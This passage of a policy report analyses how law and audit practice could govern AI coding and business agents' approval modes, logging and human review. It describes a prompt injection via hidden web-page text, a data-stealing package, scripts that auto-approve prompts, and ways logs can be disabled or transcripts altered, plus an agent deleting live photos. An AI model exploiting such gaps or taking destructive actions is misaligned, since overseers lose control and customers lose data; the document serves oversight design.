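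Article 26 covers deployers, including the retailer (European Commission, *Article 26*). The retailer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, whether the system makes the decision or only assists.

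A mode could matter most under the duty to follow instructions. The retailer breaks Article 26 by turning on automatic sending if the supplier's instructions require a recruiter to approve every rejection, but not if they describe automatic sending as a normal option. In practice, whether the Act requires approval can therefore depend on a private company's manual. The supplier still has to account for foreseeable misuse in its risk management, so it should not write "approval required" in the manual and leave the automatic mode one click away.

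Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who confirmed each match. The Act has no such requirement for recruitment, and it does not explicitly require any system to log its mode. But the logs must help people find risky situations and monitor the system, which would be difficult at the retailer if they didn't show who approved each rejection. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Germany's rule for cars is more generous to victims because it requires the record of who was driving to be kept for three years after an accident.

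### When the employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's much heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider is then no longer responsible for that system under the Act, but it must cooperate and supply the necessary information.

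A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment of the system and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. How the retailer gets its agent to send emails unattended is therefore important:

- **It uses a switch that the supplier built and assessed.** The retailer remains a deployer, because the supplier planned for the change.
- **It writes a script that presses "approve" on every email.** The supplier did not plan for this, and the script removes the oversight it designed. The retailer may have become the provider.
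- **It uses a general office agent that its supplier has consistently excluded from recruitment.** The retailer becomes the provider by changing the agent's purpose, even if a recruiter approves every email.

The script and the built-in switch have the same effect on applicants, but only the script is likely to make the retailer a provider. The rule sensibly assigns responsibility for design, since the supplier had no chance to test the script. But it is a poor way to detect increases in autonomy, because companies most often make an agent run unattended by using a setting the supplier built in.

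The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE. The guidelines could settle whether a script that answers approval prompts counts as a substantial modification.

### What changes when the retailer flips the switch

This example assumes that the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply, and that the supplier built the automatic mode and permits its use in the instructions. The recruiter used to read every application and sometimes overturned the agent's choice.

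| Duty | Who bears it | Recruiter approves | Agent sends by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Design suitable oversight (Article 14) | Supplier | Screens that let the recruiter judge and overturn each rejection | Measures suited to an unattended agent, such as a delay and a stop control |
| Assign competent people to oversight (Article 26) | Retailer | The recruiter who approves | Someone who monitors and can intervene |
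| Tell applicants about the system (Article 26) | Retailer | Yes | Yes |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Each for the logs it controls | Yes | Yes |
| Find an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR | Retailer | Probably not needed | Needed |
| Give notice, opt-outs and access in California | Retailer | Not needed if the recruiter meets the three conditions | Needed, with exceptions to the opt-out |

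The largest changes come from privacy law and affect the retailer. In Germany, it would struggle to find an exception. It could argue that automatic rejection is necessary before it can offer anyone a contract, but a recruiter was doing the job until the switch, which suggests that it is not. The argument would be stronger if one post drew tens of thousands of applications. Consent is also doubtful, because applicants who want the job are in a weak position to refuse. Even if the contract or consent exception applied, applicants could ask for a person to intervene and could contest the decision.

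The supplier should have assessed both modes before selling the product, so it has less to do when the retailer changes the setting. It may not even know about the change. None of the duties in the table requires the retailer to report the change to a regulator.

The AI Act provisions in the table do not apply until December 2027, so Article 22 of the GDPR is the main limit on the retailer's German operation until then. Even after that date, Article 111 of the AI Act exempts private companies' systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier that adds an automatic mode to an old product might lose the exemption, but a customer who turns on an existing mode probably would not affect it.

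### Agents that don't make decisions about people

None of these binding rules would treat the photo company's three configurations differently. Deleting files is not a decision about a person in the sense of Article 22 or California's rules, and tidying a database is not a high-risk purpose. Under the AI Act, every company that uses AI must support its staff's understanding of it. This duty was stronger before the 2026 amendment, when companies had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

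Guidance covers many more agents. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which MDDI launched on 22 January 2026, applies to all organisations that deploy agents there, including agents they bought. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes the framework's four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. The framework also addresses automation bias, according to Computer Weekly, so adding an approve button is not enough to follow it properly.

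The framework would have been useful to the photo company, because limiting the agent's access to live data is the kind of step it recommends. But following it is voluntary, unless a customer makes it binding by writing it into a contract. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, and that accountability comes from other laws.

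In the United States, the standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. According to Pillsbury, NIST set deadlines of 9 March for comments on securing agents and 2 April for comments on a paper about agent identity.

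Approval modes are not one of the three areas, but the work on identity could help with them. If an agent and its user share an account, other systems may record the agent's actions under the user's name. In that case, the retailer's mail server could not show whether the recruiter or the agent had sent a rejection. A separate identity for the agent would fix that, but it would not show whether anyone had approved the email. Pillsbury expects the resulting standards to influence what buyers require and supervisors do, so even voluntary standards could determine which records an agent has to produce.

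## Should a rule attach to the product, the mode or the action?

A rule that distinguishes between the photo company's three configurations could attach to the most autonomous mode the product can reach, the mode an organisation has authorised for a job, the mode in force when something happens, or the individual action.

A useful test is a coding tool that has approval on by default but can be switched to auto mode with one keypress. Claude Code is close to this for organisations that use Anthropic's HIPAA configuration. According to Anthropic's documentation, their terminal sessions start in Manual mode and display the shortcut for switching. Suppose the photo company has authorised only the approval mode for work near live data but has not locked it. At 2:00 p.m. the engineer presses the key. At 2:10 the agent requests the deletion of the customers' photos, and the reviewer model allows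 it.

| The rule attaches to | At 2:00, when the engineer presses the key | At 2:10, when the agent requests the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The highest reachable mode | Nothing changes, because the provider had to meet the duties for auto mode before selling the tool | The deletion runs |
| The authorised mode | The engineer breaks the company's rule; a lock would have made the keypress useless | The deletion runs, but with a lock it would have waited for the engineer |
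| The mode in force | Stricter duties begin | The deletion runs unless those duties include a block |
| The action | Nothing changes | The deletion waits for a person |

A person sees the request only if the company has locked the mode or the rule covers the action itself.

### The highest mode a product can reach

A regulator can check a product's highest mode before anyone buys it, without relying on promises about how customers will behave. The Pentagon's rule for weapons with two modes works roughly this way. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to developers to describe how their agents behave. The assessor might not have to run the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores the code that operates an agent for its possible impact and the oversight it allows, and demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a framework for building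 agents. Inspecting code could reveal a built-in bypass switch, but not a mode the provider can turn on later from its own servers.

A provider could avoid the rule by moving the risky mode outside the product. It could sell a tool that always asks for approval and let another company sell an add-on that answers "yes" to every prompt. The certificate would be accurate, but many customers would still run the tool unattended.

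Careful customers would bear much of the cost. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity can all run commands without approval, so they would all fall into the top class, and a company that had locked its agent in Manual mode would still pay for safeguards designed for bypass mode. A fairer rule would depend on the most permissive mode available in each deployment. An administrator could then reduce the company's duties by disabling auto and bypass modes, which would give companies a reason to use the lock.

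### The mode a company has authorised

The same agent may be safe to leave alone with test data and dangerous near live data, and the company using it is best placed to know which it is working on. ExxonMobil's framework, *Separating Capability from Permission*, leaves this decision to the company. It has five levels of allowed autonomy:

| Level | The person's role | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
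| A1, "hands on" | Does the work | Carry out one limited task when called |
| A2, "instructions on" | Gives instructions and makes decisions | Advise, but not act |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Carry out several steps, if a person approves them, can reverse them, or has other means of limiting the damage |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits | Carry out open-ended work without approval of each step, even if some steps are irreversible |
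| A5, "mind off" | Sets policies | Make and carry out decisions within those policies |

A separate scale, from C1 to C5, rates what the system is technically capable of. Reviewers choose the allowed level in these steps:

1. They rate the capability of the whole system, which sets an upper limit. A C4 system can have at most level A4.
2. They consider whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions and who is accountable.
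3. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level.
4. If it is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

ExxonMobil applied this to an agent system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervisor agent passes requests to four specialist agents. Each specialist rates only C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose its cause and start a job to fill in the missing data, so the system rates C4. ExxonMobil runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. A second system, which helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year, rates C3 but may only give advice (A2), because a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

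The two cases show how reviewers assign levels, but they don't measure whether the levels prevented any harm. The reasoning in the data case also relies a little too heavily on repairs being reversible. People can't reverse a fault they haven't noticed, and the case itself includes a warning about "silent data-quality regressions".

The bigger difficulty for a rule about modes is that A3 covers several of them. An agent can be at A3 while a person approves every action, or while it acts alone on work that someone can undo, such as changes to code in a repository with a full history. If the photo company had authorised "A3", the engineer's keypress might not have broken the rule. The authorisation would need to name the permitted modes and the systems they apply to.

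A company can also authorise Manual on paper while leaving auto mode one keypress away. ExxonMobil's data system has technical controls against an unsanctioned move to A4, and these protect the data more than the label does. The process also requires substantial resources. ExxonMobil added the levels to a two-year-old review system that already had risk questionnaires and trained advisers. A small photo company would probably have to rely on a short list of permitted modes and a lock on the mode setting.

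### The mode in force

Basing duties on the active mode is fair to people who keep approval on, because they don't bear the burdens of a mode they never use. German traffic law takes a similar approach to drivers' duties.

But the photo company has only ten minutes between the keypress and the deletion. In that time, software could keep a fuller log, cut off access to the live store or limit the number of deletions, but the company could not carry out a risk assessment or train the engineer. A rule of this kind therefore works only for duties that software can perform immediately.

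The name of a mode can also be misleading. Nearly half of the active terminal users in Anthropic's June 2026 data had a rule approving almost any shell command in advance, so even in Manual mode most shell commands could run without asking them. Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode, so a law with lighter duties for Manual could reward users for choosing the less supervised setting. To avoid this, regulators would have to look at which actions went to a reviewer, which requires a record of every tool call.

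### The single action

An action rule applies in every mode, so changing the mode does not avoid it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes rules of this kind for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs applications across groups of servers. The limits depend on the type of tool and the environment:

| Type of tool | Development | Staging (final testing) | Production (live) |
|---|---|---|---|
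| Observe: read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose: draft a change or do a trial run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change before it takes effect |
| Act: change something directly | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Destroy: delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

The "propose" row lets an agent do most of its work without interruption and gives a person one finished change to read. The design also checks the details of each request, because the tool's name may not show whether the request is dangerous. For example, the same tool can add copies of a running application or reduce them to zero, which takes the application offline.

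Keeping such rules consistent is difficult, even in the paper's own examples. According to the table, an agent may restart a development application without approval, but the paper's sample policy would refuse the request because its only restart rule covers production. Another sample rule stops agents deleting applications in any environment, although the table allows this with approval outside production. The samples are only illustrations, and these mistakes make the policy too strict. A real company could as easily make its policy too lenient, for example by giving a live system a name that the policy treats as a test system's.

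An agent can also do serious damage through actions that are individually too small to need approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. Hidden text on a supplier's web page leads it to treat a rival as out of stock. It then overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review, with every order within the limit. A cap on total spending, or on the number of orders from one supplier, would have caught this sooner.

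Some dangerous actions look ordinary. Willison (2026) imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running its tests. The program that fetches them steals the user's data. A rule about downloads would catch this only if it covered every download from an unfamiliar source, which would produce a lot of approval prompts.

### When is a review worth its cost?

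Requiring approval for an action makes financial sense if:

chance of harm × share of harmful actions the reviewer catches × size of the harm > cost of the review

Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause harm, and a review costs one dollar, or about 30 seconds of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. The dollar amounts are the average loss each review prevents.

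| Reviewer | Share caught | If the harm is $500 | If the harm is $50,000 | Harm at which a $1 review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 13.6% | 7 cents | $6.80 | About $7,400 |
| A reviewer model | 89% | 45 cents | $44.50 | About $1,100 |
| A person checking what the model allowed | A further 0.6% | Less than a cent | 28 cents | About $175,000 |

Review by a person who performs like the testers is worth a dollar for the $50,000 harm but not for the $500 one. If a reviewer model has already checked the action, that person's review isn't worth a dollar even for the $50,000 harm. Review by someone who caught half of what the model missed would be worth it, because it would prevent an average loss of $2.75. Whether to add a person therefore depends on whether they have information that the model lacks, such as who owns the files. A model's check should cost far less than a dollar.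 If it cost one cent, it would pay for itself once the harm exceeded about $11.

The one-in-1,000 chance is an assumption, and the real figure varies widely between actions. If one in 20 requests to delete from the live store were harmful, human review would prevent an average loss of $340 per request for the $50,000 harm. Reviewing only selected actions also costs less. If an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a week, having a person check all of them would cost $10,000. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, and reviewing only that share would cost $80 a week.

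The formula leaves out the harm from refusing safe actions and from waiting for an answer. It also gives a company the wrong result if someone else bears the loss. The photo company pays for the review, and if it counts only its own losses and not its customers' lost pictures, it will review too little. That is a good reason to require review by law.

Mistakes can also spread when later actions build on earlier ones that nobody checked. Darapaneni and colleagues include this in a formula for the average cost per action:

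T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that run without review, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β is how strongly mistakes spread. If mistakes spread and h is less than c, the cheapest share is (c − h) ÷ 2βh, up to a maximum of 100%. With a one-dollar review and β at 1.5, this gives:

- 78% unreviewed if the expected harm is 30 cents;
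- 8% unreviewed if it is 80 cents;
- none unreviewed if it is a dollar or more.

In the 30-cent example, the best mix costs about 73 cents an action, compared with 75 cents for no review, so finding the exact optimum hardly matters. The formula assumes that a review removes all the harm, but reviewers like Anthropic's testers would leave 86% of it. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action or how far mistakes spread in a real deployment. Their conclusion that a company needs different levels of autonomy for different kinds of action holds even if the numbers are wrong.

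### Does every consequential action need a person?

Several governments want a person to approve the most serious actions. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on adopting AI agents. TechInformed reports that they recommend human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as resetting systems, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. They also want requests to delete logs held until a person approves them. According to CyberScoop, the agencies want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. IMDA, Singapore's communications and media regulator, recommends checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of human oversight.

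Anthropic argued in February 2026 that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, also argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. Both companies sell tools that replace those prompts with automated review. Resilient Cyber's commentary *The human in the loop illusion* calls experienced users' move from approving to monitoring "a deliberate shift in oversight strategy". Anthropic also describes a shift in strategy but does not call it deliberate.

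The two sides' positions overlap. Anthropic objects to approval for every action, while the agencies want it for a small number of serious ones. Anthropic's documentation explains how to require a person's approval in auto mode before the agent pushes code or opens a pull request (a proposed code change). The two sides disagree mainly about whether a regulator should prescribe approval and how many actions should need it. "Sending data out of the network" could cover a large part of a coding agent's normal work, and requiring approval for all of it would bring back the fatigue that Anthropic describes.

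Neither side has tested the arrangement the agencies recommend. Anthropic's February data covered users' habits, not whether those habits prevented harm. Its later experiment tested people who saw a dangerous command among routine ones. People might do much better with two prompts a week, each about something serious. But Anthropic's alternative is hard to enforce, because an engineer who is at lunch while the agent runs on a laptop could claim to be in a position to intervene.

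Other critics would restrict the agents themselves. Willison would limit what they can access. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy.

A short list of actions that always need a person's approval seems justified, provided someone checks that the approvals work. A company could use Anthropic's method of occasionally replacing an approval prompt with a harmless imitation of a dangerous one and counting how many people refuse it. If almost nobody refused, the company would need to redesign the prompt or remove the agent's access.

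### Who may raise the mode?

None of these rules works well if anyone can change the mode at any time, so switching needs its own rule. It should be harder to switch an agent to a mode with less human approval than to one with more. Anyone who sees a problem should be able to switch an agent to Manual immediately.

Switching to a mode with less human approval has become easier in Claude Code. In March 2026, according to Anthropic, developers had to start the program with a special option before auto mode appeared among the choices. Now auto mode is normally available from the start, and users can also switch to it while answering a prompt about a command, when they may be most tired of prompts.

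For work near live data, the photo company could require the consent of whoever is responsible for that data, since the engineer gains the convenience and others bear much of the risk. If a contract promises customers that a person will approve deletions, the company would need their consent too. The higher mode should also end with the job, as a bypass permit does in a process plant. Otherwise, an engineer who raises the mode for a harmless task in the morning may forget by the afternoon that it is still on.

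A change of mode should also affect actions already waiting to run. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates the most authority an agent may ever have, which its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) sets, from the authority it has now. In one example, a trading agent gets permission for an order, but its trading limit falls while the order is queued. Each permission carries a version number, so the system can detect that this one is out of date and reject the order. Shajari tested the mechanism only with a simulated broker. A coding tool could use the same method. When someone switches from auto to Manual, the tool could ask the user to approve any commands that the reviewer model has approved but the harness has not yet run.

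Under Shajari's scheme, authority can also rise again automatically when conditions improve, as long as it stays below the maximum. This is convenient for a trading limit, but with a coding agent it could mean that auto mode returns while the engineer still believes Manual is on. The harness should at least get the engineer's confirmation first.

The provider can raise the mode for far more people than any engineer can. Anthropic gave about a week's notice of each change to its default settings, in Claude Code in August and in its other apps in October, although it promised to notify Enterprise administrators before changing theirs. A week is very little time for a company to find out which of its sessions will change, test them and tell its staff. A better rule would require providers to notify administrators directly at least a month ahead, and to get their agreement before applying the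 new default to existing deployments.

The duty to give notice should cover any change in who approves actions, even one the provider expects to improve safety. A customer may have arranged its permissions, contracts and staffing around a person's approval, and those arrangements don't change automatically when a model takes over. Anthropic could reasonably object that this delay would do harm. If auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people do, some of them get through during every extra week in Manual. A provider that discovers a serious fault in its reviewer model should still be able to turn it off at once and tell customers afterwards.

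## How can an auditor establish which mode was in force?

Suppose an auditor visits the photo company three weeks after the deletion. The engineer remembers approving something that afternoon, and the settings file gives Manual as the starting mode. The auditor has five questions to answer:

1. Which modes could the session have reached?
2. Which mode was on when the agent requested the deletion?
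3. Who or what had set that mode?
4. Who or what approved the deletion?
5. Did the approval mean anything, given how often this reviewer notices a dangerous command?

An auditor can answer the first question from the settings and the code. The next three require a record that the harness made at the time, and the last requires a test of the reviewer.

### A minimal record

Claude Code and Codex can both export events through OpenTelemetry, a common format for sending software logs to a company's own monitoring system, but both leave the export off by default. The table shows a minimal record for each tool call, using the example of the deletion at 2:10 p.m., ten minutes after the engineer switched to auto mode. The last two columns draw on Anthropic's *monitoring usage*, OpenAI's documentation from May 2026 and Vaughan's *Codex CLI Observability* (2026).

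| Field | Example | Claude Code export | Codex export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2:10:07 p.m. | Yes | Yes |
| Agent and model version | Main agent, with the model's full name | Model in a linked event; sub-agents have their own ID | Model |
| Harness version | 2.1.312 | Yes | Yes |
| Mode | Auto | With each decision | Approval policy and sandbox, at the start of the session |
| Source of the setting | The engineer, by keyboard shortcut at 2:00 | For most changes during a session, but not for the starting mode | Not documented |
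| Permissions | Can delete from the live store | Not the account's rights | The sandbox, but not the account's rights |
| Exact action | The full deletion command | Only if someone turns this on | For commands that ran |
| Reviewer | The reviewer model, with its version | Yes, but without the reviewer model's version | User, configuration or reviewer model |
| Decision | Allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Time taken to decide | 1.4 seconds | Only in a beta feature | Not documented |

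The time a person takes to approve an action is useful evidence mainly when it is very short. Someone who approves a 40-line script in under a second has not read it, but a 20-minute delay may only mean that the person was away from their desk.

Neither product can record everything the agent's account can reach, because those rights are set in other systems, such as the photo company's cloud store. The company would need to keep its own dated copy of those rights and update it whenever they change.

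### Tying an approval to one action

An approval in the log proves little if the agent could have used it for a different command. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* prevents this with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of text. At the photo company, the design would work like this:

1. The agent requests the deletion of a folder called "test-leftovers". The harness holds the request and computes a hash of the tool's name and its arguments.
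2. The engineer approves, and the harness stores the hash with the approval.
3. Just before running the command, the harness computes the hash again. If the agent has changed the folder to "live-photos", the two hashes differ and the command does not run.

The approval also expires, because the same command would produce the same hash at 5 p.m. even if the folder then contained files that the engineer never saw.

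A hash reveals changes only to the text that goes into it. If the engineer approves a command to run "cleanup.py", the agent could then rewrite that script without changing the command. The harness should include the script's contents in the hash and, for a deletion, the list of files. The paper reports no measurements, but an auditor could test the hash check in a few minutes by altering a command after approval and seeing whether it still runs.

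Claude Code gives each tool call an ID that links the decision to the result. The approval step can rewrite a command, so the ID does not prove that the command stayed the same. Anthropic warns that the logged details of the decision and the result may differ in that case, so an auditor should compare them.

### Reading the exports

Since version 2.1.301, Claude Code has attached the mode to each decision it logs. The field for the source of the decision is harder to interpret, because the value "config" covers nearly everything that happens without a prompt. These are the entries for the three configurations of the photo deletion, plus a fourth case that is easy to mistake for human approval:

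| What happened | Source | Mode | Reviewer model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the engineer clicked "Yes" | user_temporary | default | None |
| B: the reviewer model allowed it | config | auto | allow |
| C: bypass mode was on | config | bypassPermissions | None |
| Manual mode, but an existing rule allowed it | config | default | None |

An auditor who looked only at the mode would conclude that a person had approved the command in the last row. The entry also doesn't show whether the rule was the engineer's, the team's or the administrator's. An approval given at an earlier prompt for the rest of the session can produce the same entry. Claude Code briefly exported a separate event that could identify the settings file a rule came from, but Anthropic withdrew it in version 2.1.312.

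When a saved rule approves a command in a script, Claude Code may log "user_permanent", the same value it logs when a person first chooses "don't ask again". An auditor could therefore mistake a choice made months ago for a fresh approval.

Claude Code can log a block when the reviewer model's check fails partway through, so an auditor could mistake a service fault for a run of correctly blocked actions.

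A separate event records each change of mode, with the old mode, the new one and usually the trigger, such as the Shift+Tab shortcut. That event would show what happened at 2:00 p.m. at the photo company. Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent for general work, also exports the mode and verdict, although it labels auto mode "Automatically approve" for users.

Codex's documented events include the approval policy only when a session starts. If the user changes the policy later, the auditor may have to infer the change from what ran without a prompt. The documentation from May distinguishes only between decisions by the user and by the configuration. But *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) had already given the reviewer model's approvals their own label in March. Vaughan reported in April that Codex exported nothing when it ran as a server for other programs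 to call.

In another post, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, Vaughan (2026) argues that these logs let an organisation prove that no shell command ran in production without a matching rule or a person's click. They can't prove this if part of Codex's use produces no log. Vaughan also recommends keeping a 10% sample for routine monitoring. This makes sense for measuring speed or cost, but it would leave a nine in ten chance that the approval event an auditor needs is missing.

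### Inspecting settings and code

An auditor doesn't need to run the agent to find out which modes are possible. At the photo company, the auditor would check whether the managed settings disable auto and bypass modes, and whether any start-up script turns either one on.

The policy must also have reached every computer. Claude Code can export an event at the start of each session that lists the sources of managed settings it found, and another event if those settings change. An extra option adds a hash of the whole policy to the event. If one laptop out of 50 has a different hash, the auditor knows which one to examine.

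When a company has built its own agent, the auditor may need to read the code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a trial of this method on ten applications built with AutoGen. Three researchers looked for settings that control, for example, whether the agent consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never. They also checked whether code ran inside a container, which limits the damage it can do to the computer. Seven of the ten got the highest autonomy score for human involvement because their agents never consulted the user.

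The researchers agreed reasonably well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less about what actions an application could take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. This seriously weakens an audit, because the damage an application could do depends on those tools.

Even a plain setting can mislead an auditor. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" ask for human input may carry on after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. In some applications, one agent talks to the user while other agents work without human input, so an auditor who finds a step for human input in the code can't conclude from that alone that a person sees the important actions.

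An auditor can learn from an agent's code which modes it has, but not which one was on at a given time. Code inspection also misses whatever depends on use, including how people respond to prompts and how the agent behaves in an unfamiliar environment.

Most developers followed AutoGen's default settings for oversight, but one application, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protected container. An auditor with limited time could therefore start with the defaults and look for overrides.

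### What developers disclose

Customers and outside researchers often can't see the code, so they depend on what developers publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, documents 30 agent products using public information and correspondence with developers. It classed 13 of them as operating at frontier levels of autonomy, but developers had published any safety evaluation of the agent for only four of those. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, and there was no information about outside testing for 23.

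Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but a customer can't rely on an unpublished test. A published test is of limited use if it doesn't state which mode was tested, because a low rate of harmful actions in manual mode is weak evidence of how the product behaves in auto mode.

The Index also shows why one autonomy rating per product is not enough. It rated business platforms at the two lowest levels of Feng and colleagues' scale for the stage when a customer is designing an agent, and at the third to fifth levels for when the agent is running.

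### Testing the reviewer with planted requests

Airports have a well-established way to check whether human reviewers are paying attention. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags or misses the picture, the software reveals that it was a test, and the airport can calculate how many planted threats its screeners catch.

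In the same way, a company can plant fake dangerous commands among its approval prompts. The harness records the engineer's answer and discards the fake command either way. It then shows the engineer a notice that the prompt was a test, followed by the agent's real request, which still needs a decision.

The number of tests depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a margin of error d at the usual 95% confidence level, the approximate formula is:

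n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected catch rate. If the engineers perform like Anthropic's testers, p is 0.136. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 0.0025, or about 181 tests.

| Expected catch rate | Tests for a margin of 5 points | Tests for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, like the hired testers | 181 | 46 |
| 89%, like Anthropic's reviewer model | 151 | 38 |
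| Unknown (50% is the worst case) | 385 | 97 |

If 50 engineers each saw one planted command a week, the company would have its 181 results in under four weeks. A single engineer would need about three and a half years, so the method can measure a team but is poorly suited to grading individuals. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which isn't true when the same few people answer repeatedly.

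A much smaller test can still disprove an optimistic claim. If 20 engineers each see one planted command and three refuse it, the true catch rate probably lies between 3% and 38%. This range is wide, but it rules out a claim that the team catches half of all dangerous commands.

The company should also count how often reviewers refuse safe commands. Reviewer models need the same tests as human reviewers. Models are easier to test because the tests don't interrupt anyone, but the tester should submit each request several times, since Claude Code's reviewer model gave different answers to identical requests in Yang and colleagues' study. The company should repeat the tests when the provider changes the model.

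At the earlier estimate of $1 per human review, 181 planted tests would cost about $181 in engineers' time. Writing believable commands would probably cost more. The results would overstate how well reviewers do if the commands were obvious fakes, such as "delete everything", and understate it if only an expert could recognise the danger.

Planted tests may also raise the alertness they measure, because people find rare things harder to spot and planting dangerous commands makes such commands less rare. That is a benefit if the tests are permanent, but the results won't apply to a team that has none.

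Staff should know that the tests exist, but not when they will happen. Secret tests could make engineers feel that their employer is trying to trap them, and in some countries the employer may need agreement from staff representatives to run them. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technology that monitors employees. Reporting results for the team as a whole and using them to improve the prompts would damage trust less than punishing people who click "Yes".

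Fake commands also create a safety risk, because an engineer who has seen several harmless ones may approve a real dangerous command, thinking it is another test. The company should therefore tell staff to refuse anything suspicious and never penalise them for refusing a real command that turns out to be safe.

### Who controls the log?

The photo company keeps the log that an auditor would use to judge the company, and the engineer may be able to switch that log off. In Claude Code, a developer's own setting can stop the log's export unless the managed settings lock it. A shared project file can also stop the export, unless the variable is set somewhere that takes priority over that file. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex's export settings belong in the user's own configuration file rather than the project's. This stops a downloaded project from redirecting the log, but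 the user can still change the settings unless an administrator manages that file.

The agent may also be able to alter evidence on the computer where it runs. Anthropic's reviewer model blocks the agent by default from writing to Claude Code's saved session transcripts, but not in bypass mode. Claude Code also deletes those transcripts after 30 days by default, so a company that discovered its loss after six weeks would no longer have them.

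Vaughan suggests sending events to storage where no one can change them later. This protects the events that arrive, but it can't reveal events that nobody sent. To find those, the auditor needs a second record from a system that neither the engineer nor the agent controls, such as a deletion log kept by the cloud store. If that log shows the agent's account deleting photos at 2:10 and the agent's log has no matching tool call, a record is missing. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes a single trace that links the original request, the approval and the server's own audit entry, which would make the comparison much easier.

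Claude Code logs each sub-agent's own mode with its tool calls, and since version 2.1.310 it has also logged which agent started the sub-agent. An auditor can therefore trace a deletion back through a chain of agents if every computer runs that version or later.

The logs show only some remote changes. Claude Code can log new managed settings that arrive during a session and a mode change after auto mode becomes unavailable, but the decision events don't identify the version of the reviewer model. If the provider changed that model on its own servers between the deletion and the audit, a new test might not show how the earlier version would have behaved, and the auditor would have to ask the provider.

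### Privacy

A log detailed enough for an audit can also be used to monitor staff. Claude Code's events can include an employee's email address and a record of active working time, and the full commands may contain passwords or customers' data. Anthropic and OpenAI leave out the text of users' prompts by default and advise companies to filter sensitive fields.

If the commands were removed altogether, the auditor could not tell what anyone approved. It would be better to keep the mode, decision and hash in the ordinary log and the full command in a separate store that only investigators can open. Investigators could then use the hash to confirm that the two records match. An ordinary hash can reveal a short command, because someone can hash likely guesses until one matches. Anthropic gives the same reason for leaving its policy hash off by default. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation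 would prevent this.

The company also has to decide how long to keep the log. The EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems is a sensible starting point even for agents the rule doesn't cover.

### Do certificates cover the mode?

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's management system, not individual products. Under the standard, the organisation should decide when its AI systems record events, which should include at least the time they are in use, but it can largely choose what they record. The photo company could therefore hold a certificate without logging the mode of any tool call.

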